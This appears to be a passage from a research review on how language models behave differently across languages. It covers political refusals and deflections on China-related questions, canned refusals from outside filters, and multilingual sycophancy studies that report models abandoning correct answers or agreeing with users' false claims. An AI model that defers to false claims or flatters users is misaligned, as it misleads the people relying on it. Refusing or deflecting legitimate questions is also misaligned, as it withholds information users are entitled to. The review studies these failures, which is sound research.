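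The gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about a foreign country was about 62 percentage points in English but only about 20 in Chinese. If Chinese text were the main cause of these refusals, the gap should be larger in Chinese. It was smaller partly because the models deflected more often in Chinese, giving heavily qualified answers or pointing to official channels without openly refusing. Deflections made up 23.0% of political answers in Chinese and 2.2% in English. Counting them as refusals reduced the difference between the languages but did not eliminate it.

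These results fit better with a rule about China that applies in both languages than with one learned only from Chinese text. But the American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, so Chinese regulation can't be the only cause. Those models may have learned to respond cautiously because of the risks that organisers face in China. Liu and colleagues do not claim to know whether the behaviour comes from pretraining, post-training or rules outside the model.

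### The form of a refusal

The wording of a refusal can reveal where it comes from. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, analysed 156,486 answers by 14 models from 2024 to requests for information about 2,371 political figures, in the six official languages of the United Nations. They divided the refusals into three types:

- **Error refusals**, where the service returns an error message instead of an answer.
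- **Canned refusals**, where the same text appears in reply to many different questions.
- **Generated refusals**, which the model writes itself.

The first two types probably come from filters outside the model, which are a direct form of developer policy. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian, and both gave canned refusals. For example, when asked about Hunter Biden in Russian, YandexGPT only said that many websites had information and offered a search link. These refusals are some of the clearest evidence of a language difference that does not come from pretraining text.

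Generated refusals are harder to interpret. Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages, but some refusals were just statements that the model did not know the person. These could reflect a failure to recognise the name rather than anything political.

Chinese models showed no matching tendency to refuse more in Chinese. DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic, although they refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) measured how positively 19 models described political figures, and found differences both between developers' regions and between languages. Chinese models made for users in China also differed from those made for an international market, which suggests that the intended audience matters as well as the country of origin.

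### DeepSeek's judgements in Mandarin

On a particular subject, the effect of language can also depend on who developed the model. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) asked six models in nine languages how acceptable certain actions were. Some scenarios involved institutions, such as bribing an official or evading tax, while control scenarios involved private matters, such as deceiving a friend. The study also compared DeepSeek's ratings with those of four Western models.

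The difference between the models is the chance that a random Western rating is more permissive than a random DeepSeek rating, minus the chance of the reverse. It was 0.158 for institutional scenarios in Mandarin, −0.057 for private ones in Mandarin and 0.046 for institutional ones in English. Only the first was statistically significant. DeepSeek was therefore stricter than the Western models mainly on institutional scenarios in Mandarin.

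The two controls rule out general strictness on DeepSeek's part and a general effect of Mandarin on its judgements. Powdthavee attributes the result to political content moderation, but DeepSeek may also have learned from different Chinese text about corruption, which the comparison can't exclude. The comparison was exploratory and included only one Chinese model, so it is much weaker evidence of policy than a canned refusal.

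The same study tested whether models judge institutions differently in languages whose speakers live with more corruption. When scenarios left it unclear whether institutions were working, ratings differed more between languages than they did in private scenarios. These differences did not correlate significantly with differences between the countries' institutions (correlation 0.16). The correlation rose to 0.52 without Chinese, but Powdthavee decided to exclude it after seeing the data. When the scenarios openly described failing institutions, the pattern disappeared. Powdthavee proposes that obvious moral cues trigger uniform answers learned in post-training, which hide what the model learned from each language's text. The direct comparison between unclear and open scenarios was not statistically significant, so this remains a hypothesis.

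### Values in real conversations

Answers can also differ in tone and emphasis, even when their factual content is the same. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* reported on 309,815 conversations about subjective matters, such as whether to take a new job. The sample included about 5,000 conversations for each combination of three Claude models and the 20 languages most common on Claude.ai.

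A Claude model labelled each response with the values it expressed, from a list of 339 that included encouragement and accuracy. The researchers then reduced the list to four scales, based on which values tend to appear together. Responses differed most between languages on the scale from warmth to rigour. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it more often used humour and affirmed users' ideas, and most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence.

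People who use different languages may ask for different things. If Hindi speakers more often share personal projects and Russian speakers more often ask for criticism, Claude could treat the same request the same way in both languages and still appear warmer in Hindi. The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, but these categories can't capture everything about a conversation. Two people asking for feedback on a business plan may differ in experience, or in how politely they write, and Claude may respond to those differences.

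Giving the model the same prompts in translation would keep the content of the requests the same across languages, but translated prompts may not resemble what native speakers write. Agreement between results from translated prompts and from prompts written by native speakers would be more convincing than either result alone. Waight and colleagues partly followed this approach by testing both their own questions and those of real users.

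The labels are also uncertain, because Claude might recognise warmth more readily in some languages than in others. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that Anthropic checked for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not rule out some remaining bias. The four scales also account for only about 15% of the variation left after the adjustments.

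Anthropic does not know what causes the differences. It suggests that training for consistent values may work less well in languages with less data, or that some languages have more professional writing, which tends to express different values. The first explanation would mean that post-training transfers poorly to those languages, and the second that the differences come from the text. Comparing the same model before and after post-training would help to separate the two. If the difference between Hindi and Russian were already present after pretraining, the text would be the more likely source.

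### When should answers differ?

Some differences are appropriate, as in the earlier restaurant tipping example. A warmer tone may suit the conventions of one language and seem insincere in another, and Anthropic leaves open how much of this variation is desirable. But tone can also change the substance of an answer. Anthropic points out that two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could get different impressions of its quality. Both need to know if the plan has a serious flaw.

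A model fails on political questions when its answers in different languages contradict each other on a matter of fact, or when one leaves out important facts that another includes. Politeness towards Chinese readers doesn't excuse the retrained Llama model's denial that China is an autocracy. On disputed questions, such as how to end a war, a model can reasonably explain the views common among a language's speakers, but it should not present those views as its own independent assessment in one language and give a different assessment in another.

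Making every language match English would not necessarily solve the problem, because English text also reflects its writers' views. Language is a poor guide to what a user believes or where they live. Someone who asks in Russian about the war in Ukraine may live in Kyiv, and someone who asks in Chinese about Taiwan may live in Taipei.

To test why an answer changes with the language of the prompt, researchers could state the user's location in the prompt and vary it separately from the language. If Russian and Ukrainian prompts stopped getting different answers once both placed the user in Kyiv, the model had probably been using language to guess the location. If the answers still differed, the model would be responding to the language itself, and the text or training in that language would be a more likely cause.

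## Is agreeing with a user's false claim the same failure in every language?

Suppose a user falsely claims in Yoruba that the main religion in Thailand is Islam, and the model agrees. The model may be able to give the right answer in Yoruba but agree with the user anyway. Or it may be unable to recall the answer in Yoruba, so the user's claim is the best information it has. A simple count of agreements treats both cases as sycophancy.

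### Two reasons for the same rate

Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, separate these cases with a test they call the SC-matrix. They first ask a question without any pressure and record whether the answer is right (competence, C). They then challenge the answer and record whether the model changes it (sycophancy, S). The two results give four categories, shown here with invented numbers for 100 questions:

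| First answer | After the challenge | Category | English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Keeps it | Robust | 45 | 25 |
| Right | Changes it | True sycophancy | 35 | 5 |
| Wrong | Keeps it | Honest uncertainty | 15 | 35 |
| Wrong | Changes it | Uninformed deference | 5 | 35 |

The model changes 40 of its 100 answers in each language, so its overall sycophancy rate is 40% in both. In English, 35 of those 40 answers were originally right, while in Yoruba 35 were originally wrong. Teaching the model more facts in Yoruba might fix much of the problem in Yoruba but would do little for the one in English.

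Pokharel and Agrawal tested three models in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese, none of which is low-resource. They used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 100 from a multilingual version of the knowledge test MMLU. Each question came with four kinds of challenge: a flat statement that the answer was wrong, a claim that most people disagreed, a simple expression of doubt, and an emotional appeal. The table shows the share of all trials in each category, first for TruthfulQA and then for MMLU.

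| Model | Robust | True sycophancy | Honest uncertainty | Uninformed deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% / 18.0% | 23.4% / 32.1% | 11.0% / 7.5% | 41.2% / 42.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.8% / 36.6% | 22.9% / 28.2% | 9.5% / 11.3% | 26.9% / 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.5% / 60.9% | 16.5% / 18.6% | 8.3% / 6.4% | 14.7% / 14.1% |

By these figures, the models changed 64% to 85% of their wrong answers but only 21% to 64% of their right ones. A model that gets more answers wrong in one language will therefore tend to change more of its answers in that language, even if it is no more sycophantic there.

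But changing a wrong answer is often reasonable. A user who says "That is incorrect" about a wrong answer is right, and the challenges never proposed a particular alternative. In 40% to 45% of uninformed deference cases, the model changed to the right answer. This category therefore shows how stable a model's wrong answers are, but it is weak evidence of whether the model accepts false claims.

True sycophancy is the better measure, and in Qwen it varied greatly between languages. Qwen abandoned 64% of its right answers to TruthfulQA in English but only 10% in Japanese. On MMLU, the figures were 63% and 25%. Qwen was more accurate in English on both tests, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why it gave in more often in English. Post-training relies heavily on English conversations, so Qwen may have learned to defer to criticism mainly in English, but the study did not test this. GPT-5.4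 mini's rate varied much less, from 14% to 30% across all languages and both tests.

In all three models, true sycophancy tended to be higher in languages where the model was more accurate. But each correlation rests on only six languages, and a second statistical analysis found a clear link in just one of the six combinations of model and test.

### A right answer may be a guess

The SC-matrix counts a model as competent after one right answer. If a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, it should get about 15 more right by luck. About 27% of its 55 right answers would then be guesses, and if it dropped one of those to agree with a user's false claim, it would not be abandoning something it knew.

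*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference by asking seven models each question 50 or 100 times and calculating the entropy of the answers (H), which is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits its answers evenly between two options. The researchers then challenged the models by suggesting a new wrong option. On business questions, GPT-5.4 switched to it in 13.9% of cases when H was 0 and 29.9% when H was above 0. For Llama 3.3 70B on economics questions, the figures were 7.0% and 77.2%.

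Guo and colleagues' results suggest that some of the true sycophancy in the SC-matrix comes from uncertainty, though they did not compare languages. Models are often less certain in weaker languages, so uncertainty should raise the measured sycophancy rate in those languages. It therefore can't easily explain Qwen's results, in which the rate is lower in weaker languages.

Pokharel and Agrawal also found that asking the models to reason briefly in English reduced true sycophancy by 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model and test. Asking them to reason step by step in the language of the question reduced it by 13 to 33 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reasoning before answering, whichever language the model uses.

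### Agreement in 38 languages

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, covered many more languages. They tested six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters on 4,950 prompts in each of 38 languages. In one prompt, a user plans to evade taxes and asks the model to agree that taxation is basically theft. The models did not write answers. The researchers gave them one reply that agreed and one that didn't, and calculated a score for each reply y:

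score(x, y) = (1/N) Σ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

This score is the average log-probability of the reply's N tokens, given the prompt x and the tokens before them. The researchers counted a model as sycophantic if the agreeing reply scored higher. They sorted languages into three groups by resources. The last group contains Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia, which they describe as almost absent from post-training data.

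| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Almost absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Models were generally more sycophantic in lower-resource languages. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, a model specialised in Indian languages, were exceptions in the low-resource group, which is mostly Indian languages. The increase in sycophancy was about as large for neutral topics, such as diet, as for dangerous ones, such as drug use and illegal activities.

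The study does not control for knowledge. Most of the prompts express opinions, and the researchers did not check whether a model could give a sound answer without the user's view. They had models choose between fixed replies so that poor writing in weak languages would not distort the results, but a model must understand the replies to choose by content. A model that understood nothing might choose each reply about half the time. The average rate in the last column is 48%, so some of the apparent sycophancy may be close to random choice.

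The agreeing replies also tend to repeat more of the user's words. A model can copy words from the prompt even in a language it handles poorly, which could make agreement more likely for reasons unrelated to pleasing the user. This might help explain why some models chose the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

### Does splitting words into more tokens cause sycophancy?

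Shah and colleagues found that general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen were more sycophantic in languages with higher tokenizer fertility, which is the average number of tokens a model needs per word. They suggest that splitting words into many tokens weakens the model's grasp of meaning, so the behaviour it learned in post-training fails to appear. They describe the results for Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M as causal evidence, because both models have vocabularies suited to Indian scripts and did well in Indian languages.

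A correlation like this would appear even if tokenization had no effect, because languages with little training text usually have both high fertility and poor results on many tasks. Sarvam-M's developers also gave it more training in Indian languages, so its better results could come from that training. The correlation did not hold in Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the models' vocabularies, but it also means that fertility does not predict sycophancy in every model.

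The measurements also have problems. The researchers counted tokens between spaces, but Khmer, Lao and Burmese do not normally put spaces between words, so a "word" in these languages can be a whole phrase. The translation software also differed between groups, with one program used only for high-resource languages and another for most of the low-resource ones and no high-resource ones. Pairs of human reviewers checked samples in every language, but small differences in how naturally the two replies read could still affect their probabilities.

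Language family, script and resources together explained much more of the variation than resources alone. In Llama, for example, the share explained rose from 32% to 61%. But 13 of the 38 languages are the only ones in the study with their script, so the analysis can fit each of them perfectly with a separate number. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that scripts matter.

Researchers would have to train two models on the same text and conversations, but with different vocabularies, to test whether tokenization is a cause. Such experiments have shown that separate tokens can stop facts from transferring between languages, but this study did not vary the vocabulary in that way.

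### Agreement in exactly one language

*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad, 2026) looked for language-exclusive sycophancy, in which a model agrees with an opinion in one language and disagrees or stays neutral in all the others. The study took 353 opinions on abortion, atheism, climate change and feminism, attributed each to a friend of the user, and asked three models from 2024 for their stance in six languages.

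As with matching errors, some of these cases would arise by chance. If pₗ is the share of opinions a model agrees with in language l, and its answers in different languages are independent, the expected rate is:

expected rate = Σₗ pₗ × Πⱼ≠ₗ (1 − pⱼ)

Each term is the chance that the model agrees only in language l. The expected rates below use the study's count of agreements for each language.

| Model | Observed | Expected by chance |
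|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10% | 35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 31% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 39% |

None of the models exceeded the chance rate, although a third of opinions may sound like a lot. Claude was far below chance, so it often agreed with the same opinions across languages. Some combinations of languages were more common than expected. Gemini agreed with 51 opinions only in Chinese, compared with about 31 expected by chance, and GPT-4o mini agreed with 74 only in Arabic, compared with about 60.

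Overall, GPT-4o mini agreed with 45% of the opinions in Arabic and 18% in English, and Claude agreed with 21% and 3%. But a model can agree without being sycophantic, for example with the opinion that men and women should have equal rights. The agreements found only in Arabic were mainly with anti-feminist and anti-abortion opinions. A sycophantic model would agree with both sides of a debate, so this one-sided pattern looks more like a political slant learned from Arabic text.

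### What is shared and what is local?

Two studies suggest that models' tendency to agree with false claims is shared across languages. Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi (2026), in *Sounding vs. Being an Expert*, found that each model family was vulnerable on particular topics, and that this pattern persisted across English, Spanish and Portuguese. Ranaldi and Pucci (2026), in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, trained a model to choose between answering, countering a misleading claim and asking for clarification. They report that its resistance to sycophancy generalised across languages.

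How often models agree with a user's false claim seems to depend more on the language and region. Maraia and colleagues also found significant differences between regional variants of Spanish and of Portuguese. Variants of one language share most of their vocabulary, so tokenization is unlikely to explain these differences.

The situation a prompt describes may affect sycophancy more than its language does. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (Sattigeri, 2026) compared 50 English prompts with literal Hindi translations and with Hindi versions rewritten for an Indian setting. In one small Qwen model, literal translation raised sycophancy by 2 percentage points, or one prompt, and rewriting raised it by another 14 points. The rewritten prompts may have been more likely to elicit sycophancy in any language. Translating them into English would have tested this.

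Sycophancy about opinions and sycophancy about facts may also involve different mechanisms. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that added directions for sycophancy to two models' activations. In Gemma 3 12B, the factual and opinion directions were similar (cosine similarity 0.84) and worked about equally well on both kinds of sycophancy. In Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion direction changed sycophancy about opinions by 59 percentage points, but the factual direction changed it by only 19. A cross-language pattern in one kind of sycophancy may therefore not hold for the other.

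### Do newer models behave the same way?

The finding that sycophancy rises as a language's resources fall comes only from open models with at most 24 billion parameters, because Shah and colleagues needed token probabilities that the leading commercial models do not provide. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and five open models in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. It asked the models directly whether a statement was true, then put the same statement into a request for study resources or academic papers. The direct question is a rough check of what each model knows in each language.

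Most of the models challenged a false statement less often when it appeared in a request than when they answered a direct question. In every language, they also challenged a statement less often when the user attributed it to a textbook than to a friend, which again suggests a shared tendency. Most of their objections in Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba were only indirect, such as calling a false claim controversial. Five of the seven models gave the most praise in Hindi.

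Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro but not GPT-5.5, rejected false statements outright less often in Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba than in English. The difference between languages therefore appears in some large commercial models but not all. Indirect wording may be polite in some languages, but an experiment with 300 people found that ambiguous objections may fail to correct a false belief.

The study compares overall rates, so it does not show whether the statements a model accepted in a request were ones it had rejected when asked directly. To separate deference from missing or uncertain knowledge, researchers could ask each direct question several times in Yoruba and then look only at the statements the model rejected every time.
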